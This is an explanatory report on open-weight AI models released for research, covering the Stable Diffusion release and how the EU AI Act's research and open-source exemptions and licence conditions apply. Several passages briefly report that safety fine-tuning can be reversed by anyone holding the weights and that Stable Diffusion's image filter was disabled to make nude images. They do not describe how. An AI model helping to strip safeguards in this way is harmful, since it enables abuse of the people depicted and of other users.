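# Open-weight models released for research: exemptions, removed safeguards and liability for later harm

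## How a research release becomes a widely used model

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Universities and company laboratories publish such models alongside scientific papers so that other researchers can check and extend the work. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, the main website for publishing models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models by mid-2025. Businesses build software on published models, and some of that software is used by a great many people. If it harms someone, the law has to determine what the researchers who published the model owe, and to whom.

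### What a releaser gives away

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They start out random, and an automatic procedure adjusts them a little at a time as the model works through its training data, until its output scores well on a target the engineers have chosen. For a language model, that target is usually predicting the next piece of text. The finished weights hold nearly everything the training produced, and training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Anyone who has the weights and fairly standard software can run the model without asking anyone.

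People who have the weights can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This costs far less than the original training. Developers use fine-tuning to adapt models to minority languages or medical note-taking, for example. They also use it to create safeguards, the properties that make a model refuse, or be unable, to help with harmful requests. In the simplest case, a developer changes the weights by training the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Researchers have shown many times that someone else with the weights can reverse this change.

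An "open-weight" model is less open than an "open-source" one. Meta, for instance, publishes the weights of its Llama models under a restrictive licence but does not release the training code, so outsiders can run and modify Llama but cannot rebuild it. Özcan and colleagues argue that the weights matter more for risk than the licence does, because licence terms are hard to enforce. Their example is the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms forbid.

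The alternative is to keep the weights private and offer the model over the internet, through a chat application or an interface to which other software sends requests. The Chinese model Kimi K3 went through both stages in the summer of 2026. Moonshot AI launched it as an online service on 17 July and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity, Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The company could ration K3 because every request passed through its own machines. It planned to publish the weights by the end of the month, after which other organisations could host and modify K3 themselves without a subscription from Moonshot.

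The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, filter requests, ban users, repair safeguards as weaknesses turn up, and withdraw the model altogether. The UK's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that publishing the weights permanently ends all of these options, because people can copy the file, share it and run it on private systems that nobody monitors. A hosting website can delete its copy, which deters casual users but doesn't affect the copies people have already downloaded. The developer can't repair those copies either, and can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

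The same properties attract legitimate users. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own premises without sending data to anyone, and the supplier cannot alter or retire that model. Some safety research also needs the weights. Open models are also cheap. In AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost roughly $85 to run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the open models were not equally good at it.

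### Who handles the model on its way to a user

A model usually passes through several hands between the paper and the person typing a request.

| Actor | What they control |
|---|---|
| Releaser: first publishes the weights | Training data, safeguards and tests before release; the timing and the licence |
| Hosting platform: stores the files for download | The public listing, its terms of use, and removal |
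| Modifier: changes the model, usually by fine-tuning | The changes, any new tests, and whether to publish the result |
| Product builder: puts the model into software | Filters, instructions, record-keeping, and what the software can reach |
| Deployer: uses the software in professional work | The purpose, staff supervision, and the decision to stop |
| User: enters the requests | The requests, and what happens to the output |

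The releaser has most of the control over a model before publication and hardly any afterwards. A product builder further along can see what its customers do, but it may know little about how the model came to behave as it does, and it inherits any flaws in the weights. One organisation can also fill several of these roles, which makes it harder to say in which role it acted.

Responsibility for a model can mean duties to a regulator or liability to an injured person. A regulator can demand documents, tests or incident reports from a company and fine it for failing to supply them, even if nobody has been harmed. An injured person seeking compensation has to persuade a court that a particular defendant should pay. An exemption from the regulator's paperwork is no defence against that claim, and a fine paid to a public authority does not compensate the victim. The position on compensation is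 especially unsettled. Bengio and colleagues write that it is unclear who should be held accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

### Stable Diffusion, from Munich to the public

Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. It is the best-documented case of an academic model becoming a mass product, partly because a lawsuit over it produced a detailed public record, the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025).

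On 20 December 2021, Robin Rombach and colleagues in CompVis, a research group that had moved from Heidelberg University to LMU Munich under the computer scientist Björn Ommer, published a paper with Patrick Esser of the company Runway. It dealt with image generators that start from random noise and remove it step by step until the picture fits a description. Their method did this on a compressed version of the image, which took much less computing. The group put its code and weights on GitHub, a site for sharing software, a day later and added an improved version in April 2022, both as ordinary research releases.

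Emad Mostaque, the head of the London start-up Stability AI, then agreed to give Rombach and another CompVis researcher access to computing that the company rented from Amazon. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* (2022) puts this at 4,000 high-end chips over about a month. The training images came from lists of web addresses compiled by LAION, a Hamburg non-profit that Stability also supported with computing. In LMU Munich's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022), Ommer credited the added computing power and training examples with making the model one of the most powerful of its kind.

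On 10 August 2022, after trials with more than 10,000 testers, Stability announced access to Stable Diffusion for researchers, about 1,000 of them according to the trade publication ActuIA. Twelve days later the weights were open to everybody on CompVis's GitHub and Hugging Face pages. Stability announced the release on its website and recommended DreamStudio, a commercial service for using the model without downloading it. The licence, CompVis's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), lists Rombach and Esser as copyright holders and permitted commercial use. In *Stable Diffusion Public Release* (2022), Stability AI told users that ethical and legal use was "your responsibility". The download included a filter for unwanted images, which was switched on by default, but users could readily change its settings.

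By mid-October people had downloaded the open version more than 200,000 times, and DreamStudio had over 1.5 million users, who had made 170 million images. The download figure excludes copies people shared with one another. That autumn Rombach joined Stability as head of research. In November the company released version 2.0, which it had trained from scratch after filtering sexual material out of the training images as far as it could. The new release could not change the copies of version 1 already in circulation, whose documentation had acknowledged adult material in the training data and described no such filtering.

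Abuse of Stable Diffusion started before its official release. ActuIA reported that the weights had leaked early, that people on the forum 4chan were using them to make nude images, and that users could disable the filter. This is one trade report about one forum, and it doesn't show how widespread the abuse was. Bengio and colleagues treat the use of AI to make sexual images of people without their consent as well documented, but they find little systematic data on how common or severe it is, so the share that comes from Stable Diffusion and its modified versions is unknown.

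In *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023), a statement to the US Congress, Stability AI compared its models to paintbrushes and Photoshop and said that the user ultimately determines the content. In a later set of commitments, *Stable Safety*, it singled out versions "developed exclusively by Stability AI", a phrase that does not fit the version that came out of Munich. The paintbrush comparison has some force when a person sets out to make an abusive image, but it is weaker for choices that only the makers could have made, such as what to leave out of the training data.

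### How far open models trail closed ones

In December 2026, open models are months behind closed ones. That lag determines how long an ability is available only under a developer's monitoring before anyone can use it unmonitored.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days are the time since then, so such figures depend a good deal on the date of measurement. Laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

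Other measurements give longer gaps. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* covered 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason for the difference is that developers, knowingly or not, train towards the public questions. If so, the private tests are a better guide to what a model can do on an unfamiliar task, and the three-month figure understates the lag.

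For hacking ability, where a short lag is most worrying, the estimates fall in between. AISI put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on its cyber index, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

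Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). The leading ones are far larger than anything a university would normally train, but small models follow behind them. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI systems from a year or less earlier.

### The AI Act's terms and a worked example

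The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role and uses some terms slightly differently from everyday speech. A *provider* is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. *Placing on the market* means first supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, and offering it for download can count. A *general-purpose AI model* is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The most capable of these may carry *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risk that triggers extra duties. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, which serve as a rough legal measure of a model's size.

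The European Commission enforces these rules for general-purpose models and explains how it interprets them in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A language model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP normally counts as general-purpose, but the threshold is indicative, and a model above it may not count if it can do only narrow tasks. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and that enforcement has included fines since 2 August 2026.

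Suppose now that a university group in the EU trains a language model with 8 billion parameters (the count of its weights) on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments into which such models divide text. Each token costs about six operations per parameter: two to run the model on the token and four to work out how the weights should change. The training compute is therefore

6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

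The rule of thumb matches the Commission's own arithmetic in an example from the guidelines, reproduced in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, both give 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, just short of the 10^23 mark. The university's model is at about seven times that mark, roughly one-fourteenth of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

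This is a large but feasible project for a university. Judging by another of the Commission's examples, it would take about 410,000 hours on a single high-end chip, or about 17 days on a thousand of them. Most groups would have to borrow the chips from a public computing centre or, as in Munich, from a company. At the usual two bytes per weight, the resulting model takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick.

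The group trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and uploads the weights to a hosting platform the day its paper appears. A year later, thousands of products use the model. Some product builders took the original file, and others took a version that a stranger had fine-tuned. The group has never heard of most of these builders.

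## Does the AI Act's research exemption cover publishing the weights?

If the AI Act's research exemption covers publishing the weights, the university group can do so without taking on any duties under the Act. Otherwise, the group may be the provider of a general-purpose AI model, in much the same legal position as a company that gives one away. No article of the Act deals with publishing a research model. Several articles exempt research, but they differ on what counts as research and when the exemption ends.

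### The provisions in the order a lab meets them

The Act applies to a general-purpose model only when someone places it on the market. An AI *system*, which is a model combined with further components such as a chat window, can also come under the Act when someone *puts it into service*. That means supplying it directly to a deployer for first use, or using it oneself for its intended purpose. For example, a hospital that builds a diagnostic tool for its own doctors puts it into service without selling or publishing anything. The university's weights are a model without further components, so the Act applies to them only if someone places them on the market.

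Article 2(6) excludes systems and models built and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (quoted from *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). A lab that also has a product in mind fails this test, but it can rely on Article 2(8), which excludes all commercial as well as academic research, testing and development on a model or system until somebody places it on the market or puts it into service.

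Article 2(8) does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A group that wants to test a high-risk system, such as software that marks school exams, on real people needs a formal testing plan or a place in a regulatory sandbox, a trial scheme that a public authority supervises.

Article 3(63)'s definition of general-purpose models excludes any model used for research, development or prototyping before it reaches the market.

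| Provision | What it exempts | Where the exemption stops | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | Systems and models for scientific research alone | Any other purpose; no mention of publication | Yes |
| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development of any kind | Placing on the market, putting into service, real-world tests | Yes |
| Article 3(63) | Models in use for research, development or prototyping | Placing on the market | Yes |
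| Recital 25 | Explains the two exemptions in Article 2 | Product-oriented research is not "sole purpose" | No |
| Recital 97 | Models in use solely for research, development and prototyping | Placing on the market | No |
| Recital 109 | People who develop or use general-purpose models for science | No stated end point | No |

Recital 109 is the most favorable text for the university. It exempts scientific developers and users of general-purpose models from the duties of providers, and it does not require them to keep the model off the market. But recitals are only the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. A court can use them to interpret an unclear article, but not to overrule a clear one.

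### The argument that publishing ends the exemption

Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that researchers who publish a model may lose the Act's protection by doing so. Both work at the University of Tübingen, and they addressed the paper to ICML, a leading machine-learning conference whose authors publish models as a matter of routine. Their argument goes like this:

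1. A university can be a provider. The definition covers any person, public authority, agency "or other body".
2. Article 2(6) protects developing a model and putting it into service. Putting into service means own use or direct supply to a deployer, so the exemption reaches in-house research and a handover to a research partner.
3. Uploading a model for anyone to download is a separate act. It is supply for distribution, which the Act calls *making available on the market*, and the first such supply is placing on the market.
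4. Giving the model away does not help, because the definition applies "whether in return for payment or free of charge".
5. Articles 2(8) and 3(63) do not help either, since both stop once the model is on the market.

Wernick and Meding warn that a company lab that posts an early version of a system alongside a paper may bring the whole development project under the Act, not just the published file. They say this could happen long before the lab has a product, even if it always meant to comply once it had one.

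An obvious objection is that publishing a model is part of research. NeurIPS, another leading conference, encourages authors to release their code and models so that others can check the results. Wernick and Meding answer with the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines research as systematic investigation aimed at contributing to knowledge. They say one can investigate without uploading anything. This is the weakest step in the paper, because a dictionary doesn't settle what a term means in EU law, and results that nobody can check contribute less to knowledge.

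The Act's wording supports their conclusion better. Article 2(8) mentions both placing on the market and putting into service, as does the article on whom the Act covers. Article 2(6) mentions only putting into service, and a court could easily treat that omission as deliberate.

But the drafting also causes problems for Wernick and Meding's reading. Article 2(6) excludes *models* from the Act, not particular acts by their makers. If a model passes the test, the Act "does not apply" to it, and read literally that includes its publication. The Act also defines putting into service only for systems, so strictly speaking nobody can put bare weights into service. So either the word "models" in Article 2(6) has no effect, or a court has to read the article more loosely than they do.

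Another reason they doubt that Article 2(6) helps the university is that it never mentions general-purpose models, which seem to have their own exemptions in the Act. But the article does refer to "AI models", and it would be strange to read that phrase as excluding the one kind of model the Act regulates in its own right.

### What makes a supply commercial

Besides the rule about free supply, the definition requires the supply to take place "in the course of a commercial activity". For a general-purpose model, this condition can decide the case, because without commercial activity nobody has placed the model on the market, the Act doesn't apply to it, and the university needs no exemption.

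The Act does not define commercial activity. The Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules in general, gives a partial answer, which Wernick and Meding summarise fairly. Under the guide, the test is whether someone is supplying goods in a business-related context. Authorities judge this case by case, looking at how regular the supplies are, what is on offer, who the supplier is and what the supplier intends. Non-profits can also operate in a business context, but occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists fall outside it.

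Wernick and Meding favour a much broader reading, in which "commercial" covers any professional activity. They point out that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and that it names public authorities among the possible providers. Many high-risk uses of AI, such as policing and border control, are public functions, so exempting public bodies as non-commercial would defeat the Act's purpose. The Act also has an exception for personal, non-professional activity, but it applies to deployers, not providers.

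The point about public authorities is weaker than it seems, because the Act covers public-sector systems even if "commercial" is read narrowly. A police force that builds a risk-scoring system for its own officers puts that system into service, and the Act does not require putting into service to be commercial. The narrow reading leaves a gap only for general-purpose models, because the Act does not cover them until they are placed on the market. A public body could then give away a powerful model and have no obligations under the Act. Legislators may not have wanted this, but it follows from what they wrote.

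The European Commission's FAQ is less favourable to universities because it explains "placing on the market" without mentioning commercial activity. A short explanatory page can't remove that condition from the Act, but it suggests that an enforcement official might start from a definition without it.

### Freedom of science and the idea of a product

Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom of science, and recital 25 commits the Act to respecting it. On this view, Article 2(6) does not permit anyone to regulate publication merely because it doesn't mention it. Wernick and Meding quote the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero, who similarly describes the Act as "largely not applicable to research activities". They also quote a Commission page that places research, testing and development outside the Act, but the page adds "before it is marketed or put into operation",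 which leaves open whether publishing the weights is exempt.

They reply that the Act protects the freedom of science through its exemptions, so the right adds nothing to them. But their own thesis is that the exemptions are unclear, and where a text is unclear, a fundamental right is a good reason to settle the doubt in the researcher's favour. That reason isn't decisive, because the Charter permits proportionate limits on rights, and a duty to document a model interferes with publishing it much less than a ban would.

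Another objection is that the Act is at least partly product safety law, which covers finished products, and that products come from industry rather than research. Wernick and Meding answer that the Act goes well beyond product safety, and that it may be impossible to say when an AI system is finished, since the Act's own definition allows for systems that adapt after deployment. The answer is simpler for published weights, because a 16-gigabyte file that anyone can download and run is finished in every way that matters to a product builder, whatever the accompanying paper calls it. The objection is stronger for training code or a half-trained model.

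One argument for applying the Act to research releases is that some are dangerous. Wernick and Meding accept that unrestricted publication is sometimes a bad idea, in science as elsewhere, but they object that the Act provides no way to identify the dangerous cases during research. It applies rules written for manufacturers and leaves research ethics to a non-binding recital.

### The same file from a university and from a company

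The university is exempt under any reading of the Act until it releases the weights. Articles 2(8) and 3(63) cover the training and testing, and the group can send a copy of the model to a partner university for a joint study without placing it on the market.

On Wernick and Meding's reading, the university becomes the provider of a general-purpose model as soon as it uploads the weights. On the narrow reading, most of the Blue Guide's factors point away from commercial activity, because the group made a single free release, sells nothing connected with it, and wanted other scientists to check the work. The comparison with a charity or a hobbyist is imperfect, since publishing is part of a university's profession and the group had 410,000 hours of chip time, which few hobbyists have. Even so, the narrow reading fits the words of the Act better, and on these facts the university has the stronger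 case. There is no case law yet, so the group would be relying on an untested argument.

The position is also weaker if the chips came from a company that planned to sell a service built on the model, or if the group used the release to launch a spin-off. The Munich release of 2022 came before the Act, but Stability AI's part in it shows that these projects can mix academic and commercial partners. It is hardest to tell whether an activity is commercial when different kinds of partners collaborate.

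If the university also offers a demonstration page with a chat window, the model becomes a system, and the university might be putting that system into service even without any commercial activity. It would then have to rely on Article 2(6), and it is hard to argue that a page anyone can use for their work serves only science.

If a company lab trains the same model and uploads it free of charge with the same paper, its work before the release is exempt under Article 2(8). A unit that does basic research may also qualify under Article 2(6). Wernick and Meding report that commentators have accepted this for units such as Google Health in certain circumstances. But if the company sells AI services, publishes models regularly and uses them to attract developers, it is supplying this one in a business context, even if it earns nothing from it. The upload then places the model on the market on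 either reading.

The company would have a better argument that the exemption covers a one-off release with no link to its products, such as a model with deliberate flaws for others to study. The Blue Guide's case-by-case test leaves some room for this, but little for a capable general-purpose model that product builders can use immediately.

Two identical files with identical risks can therefore have different legal positions because of who posted them. That is the best reason for adopting the wide reading of "commercial", which would treat both alike. However, university groups would then take on compliance work for which, as Wernick and Meding say, they lack the time, budget and expertise.

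The paper suggests ways for researchers to reduce their exposure, but these suggestions do little for this group. Publishing weights without an interface may avoid the rules on high-risk AI, which apply to systems. It would not avoid the rules on general-purpose models, which apply to the model itself. The group could instead state that the model is for scientific research only. Wernick and Meding doubt that this would be enough for a general-purpose model, and the group would also lose the open-source exemption by restricting use.

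### Whether mass adoption can undo the exemption

The university's position should not change merely because thousands of products contain its model a year after release. Under the Act, that position depends on the university's own activity as the model's supplier, not on the business of those who build products with it. The builders are responsible for their own systems, and someone who gives a system a new, high-risk purpose can take over the role of provider.

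*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council's July 2026 amendment to the Act, takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that are already on the market when new duties begin. If the first unit of a design reached the market before then, later units of the same design are treated the same way, however many there are, and the full duties apply only if the design changes significantly. The rule doesn't apply to the university's model, but it shows legislators tying duties to the first supply and to the provider's own changes, not to popularity.

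If its free upload was not commercial, the university has never placed the model on the market. Selling a hosted version or a support contract in the second year could then be the first commercial supply, and the provider's duties would start at that point. The group would also find it hard to treat the original release as finished while the file was still on its page and people were still downloading it.

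If many products use the model, a regulator may also re-examine the documents from release day. If the announcement promoted the model to product builders, the regulator could argue that research was never its *sole* purpose and that Article 2(6) had therefore never applied. For AI systems, the Act bases intended purpose on the provider's instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. The number of products alone shows only that other people found the model useful.

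### The Digital Omnibus and the missing guidance

The Commission could have settled much of this in the Digital Omnibus on AI, the package it proposed in November 2025 to simplify the Act. It acknowledged that researchers needed guidelines on Articles 2(6) and 2(8), but according to Wernick and Meding, its main concern was medical AI.

The final amendment does not change either article, the definition of "making available on the market", or the research exclusion in Article 3(63). None of its 47 recitals explains the research exemptions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows the Act as amended, gives Article 2(6) in its old wording. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", though that complaint is mainly about the burden on high-risk systems.

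Other parts of the amendment do help researchers. The main duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Developers can also test high-risk AI for regulated products, including medical devices, in real-world conditions outside a regulatory sandbox. Wernick and Meding had asked for universities with compliance duties to get the same relief as small companies. The amendment extends one such relief, simplified technical documentation, to somewhat larger companies but does not mention universities.

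The amendment increases the legal risk for groups that publish image generators by banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban on supplying such a system applies if it is intended to produce this material, or if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A recital says that the corrections a provider must make after misuse should be reasonable for the way it released the system, and gives open-source releases as an example.

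The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million. Wernick and Meding argue that courts should read the scientific exemption in Article 2(6) narrowly where a system falls under one of the Act's bans. A group that publishes an image generator with the software to run it should therefore not count on the exemption.

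The promised guidance does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. In a statement reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission mentions requests for clarity on both research exemptions, especially for pre-clinical research and product development. The European Commission's similarly named *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), whose fourth version dates from October, cover researchers' use of AI tools in their own work.

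Guidance written for pre-clinical research might not help the university much. Wernick and Meding want the Commission to explain when academic publishing triggers the Act, how a model differs from a system, and whether a disclaimer or licence limiting a model to research has any legal effect. They think research organisations are unlikely to be a priority for enforcement, but they still expect university legal departments to be cautious and some models that the Act would have allowed to stay unpublished.

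## Does the open-source exemption apply, and what duties remain?

If uploading the weights places the university's model on the market, the group becomes a provider under the AI Act, and its duties depend on whether the model counts as open-source. The European Commission confirms in its answers to common questions that a free licence alone doesn't exempt the model from the Act. But for a provider based in the EU, such a licence can reduce the main duties from four to two.

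### One exemption for systems and another for models

The Act has separate open-source exemptions for AI systems and for general-purpose models, and they work differently.

Article 2(12), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts open-source AI *systems* from the entire Act unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. Article 5 lists the banned practices. Article 50 sets transparency rules: chatbots must make clear that they are machines, software that generates text, images or sound must mark its output as artificial, and users must disclose deepfakes. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide for open-source projects, calls the exemption "surprisingly limited".

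The open-source exemption in Article 2(12) removes few obligations. According to the Commission, a system that is not banned, high-risk or subject to the transparency rules has no obligations under the Act anyway. An open-source spam filter therefore has none with or without the exemption, while an open-source program for marking school exams has to meet the high-risk rules like any commercial rival.

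The exemption would not cover a demonstration page for the university's model, because a chat window brings the page under Article 50. It also would not cover an image-generating system that falls under the new ban on sexual images. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the July 2026 amendment, counts ten banned practices, up from eight, and an open-source licence is no defence to any of them.

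The university's weights are a model, so the relevant provisions are Articles 53(2) and 54(6). They exempt the model's provider from certain duties, but the model is still covered by the Act. Both provisions remain in force after the July amendment. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), published three days after the amendment took effect, describes the model exemption as current law. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* also lists Article 25(4), which exempts suppliers of open-source tools and components from making written agreements with the builders of high-risk systems. That article expressly excludes general-purpose models, so the university can't rely on it.

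### Which duties go and which stay

| Duty of the provider | If the model is open-source |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities: design, training, tests, computing and energy use | Falls away |
| Information for product builders: intended tasks, specifications, how to integrate the model, origin of the data | Falls away |
| A representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere | Falls away |
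| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Stays |
| A public summary of the training content | Stays |

The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, but the university's model is far below the size at which the Act presumes such risk.

The Commission reasons that open models are already fairly transparent, because anyone can inspect the weights and read how to use them. But the weights don't show what data the developer trained the model on, or whether the developer respected copyright when collecting it, so the duties concerning training data remain.

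The exemption saves a university less work than the table suggests. A group in the EU doesn't need a representative, with or without the exemption. Its paper will normally describe the model's design, training and test results, which make up much of the technical documentation. To qualify for the exemption, the group also has to publish much of the information it would otherwise have to give product builders. It mainly avoids having to document energy use and the origin of its data, and having to keep the documents up to date for as long as the model is available.

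The remaining duties are harder to meet. EU copyright law allows anyone with lawful access to a work to analyse it by computer, unless the owner has reserved that right, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. The provider must have a policy for identifying these opt-outs and complying with them. Assembling 15 trillion tokens is hard without text from the open web, so the group needs to check for opt-outs while it gathers the data, long before anyone chooses a licence for the weights. The provider must also summarise the training content using a template from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models.

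EU copyright law gives research organisations a separate right to analyse works for scientific research, and copyright owners cannot opt out of it. A university may therefore lawfully collect pages that a company would have to skip. If the university then publishes its model for everyone, including product builders, it is unsettled whether a copyright policy based on the research right satisfies the AI Act.

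A provider can't easily correct such a mistake after training. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the Commission's guidelines, they need not retrain a model if that is impossible or would be disproportionately burdensome, provided they disclose and justify the gap. The guidelines make no such allowance for newer models.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so an organisation with a turnover below €500 million can be fined up to €15 million. A university that cooperates is unlikely to face a fine close to that. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for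 general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when discussions are not enough.

The group can also sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures with a chapter on copyright. If it signs, the Commission will focus on whether the group follows the code. Otherwise, the group has to explain its own measures and may receive more requests for information.

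### What counts as open-source under the Act

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, which also set the 10^23 FLOP mark, explain the conditions for the exemption in more detail. They date from 18 July 2025, and the Commission's website showed no revision in late August 2026.

The licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* points out that a licence missing any one of these rights does not qualify. The releaser may require credit, and may require anyone who redistributes the model to use similar terms. For safety reasons, it may also verify who is downloading the model, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin.

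The releaser must not make money from access to the model. Besides charging a price, the Commission counts several less direct arrangements as monetisation:

- free academic use combined with a fee for commercial use;
- support contracts that people have to buy in order to use the model;
- offering the model only on the provider's own website, behind a paywall or alongside paid advertisements;
- collecting users' personal data, unless this serves only to keep the model secure and brings no commercial gain.

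Because of the last item, a university could lose the exemption if it asks for names and email addresses before a download and later uses them for a newsletter.

The open-source exemption allows optional paid services, including premium versions, as long as the model remains freely usable without them. An optional support contract in the second year might therefore make the university a provider but let it keep the exemption, so it would take on two main duties rather than four.

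Finally, the weights and information about the model's architecture and use must be public, so releasing only the weights and a licence is not enough. The information on use has to cover at least what kinds of input and output the model handles, what it can and cannot do, and the technical means needed to build it into a system.

None of this requires the releaser to publish the training data or the training code. The Act's definition of open source is therefore stricter than everyday usage about licence terms but looser about everything needed to rebuild a model. *Open source and AI*, an analysis by the French consultancy inno3, objects that the definition guarantees neither access to the data nor a practical way to reproduce the model. The criticism is fair if the aim is to help science, since researchers checking a result often need the data more than the weights.

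### How common licences fare

**Apache 2.0 and MIT** are standard software licences that allow all four uses and require little more than keeping the licence text and copyright notice. They satisfy the licence condition, but the provider must still meet the conditions on money and published information.

**Non-commercial and research-only licences.** A model released under one of these licences does not qualify for the open-source exemption, because the Commission gives a limit to non-commercial or research use as an example of a disqualifying term. This applies even if the releaser is a university or the model is free for everyone the licence allows to use it.

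Some licences combine open terms with bans on particular uses, such as surveillance or spreading misinformation. One example is the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, under which Stable Diffusion was released in 2022. The guidelines are not quite consistent about such bans. One paragraph allows no restrictions on use apart from credit and similar onward terms. A later one allows safety terms for uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are specific, proportionate and based on objective criteria.

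The later paragraph deals with safety terms directly, so it should prevail in the Commission's practice. A ban on using the model to develop weapons would probably be accepted, but a vague ban on "harmful" uses might not be, because nobody could say in advance what it covers. However, the guidelines don't bind a court, and the Act's recital describes users as free to use the model and doesn't mention safety terms. A licence with safety terms is therefore riskier for the provider than Apache or MIT.

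Meta's Llama licence has required companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when a Llama version came out to ask Meta for a separate licence. The Commission specifically lists thresholds based on the number of users as disqualifying, so this term is enough to lose the exemption, even though very few companies are that large. Meta's ban on military use might be allowed as a safety term. Under the guidelines, a releaser that copies these terms for its own model takes on the full set of duties, even if none of its users is near the threshold. inno3 names Llama among models whose publishers present them as open while restricting their use, a practice it calls "open washing".

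### Research-only terms or a free licence

A research-only licence best supports the university's claim to be doing research, but it forfeits the open-source exemption. Article 2(6) requires scientific research to be the model's *sole* purpose, and a research-only licence is good evidence of that because it forbids other uses. The evidence is weaker if the group tolerates commercial products built on the model or promotes them in grant applications.

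An Apache licence qualifies as open-source, but it lets anyone use the model in a product. A regulator could argue that granting this permission shows the group had more than research in mind. The group could reply that permissive licences are routine in computer science, and that it chose one so that other laboratories, including corporate ones, could build on the work without consulting lawyers. That is a reasonable answer, but it may not be enough to show a "sole" purpose.

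Which licence is better depends on how a court would settle the disputes about the research exemption. In the table, Apache 2.0 stands for any licence that meets the Commission's conditions.

| If a court decides that | Research-only licence | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| a free academic upload is not commercial | No provider duties | No provider duties |
| the upload is commercial and Article 2(6) does not cover publishing | All provider duties | Copyright policy and training summary |
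| the upload is commercial but Article 2(6) covers publishing solely for research | Probably no provider duties | Probably copyright policy and training summary |

The first outcome best fits the wording of the Act. In that case, the licence makes little difference, although restricting use to research helps show that the group is not operating in a business context.

Wernick and Meding's reading leads to the second outcome, in which the research-only licence is the worse choice because the group excludes commercial users and still has to do all the paperwork. The research-only licence is better only in the third outcome. For that, a court would have to accept that Article 2(6) extends to publication and that a licence term is enough to prove a research purpose, and Wernick and Meding doubt both.

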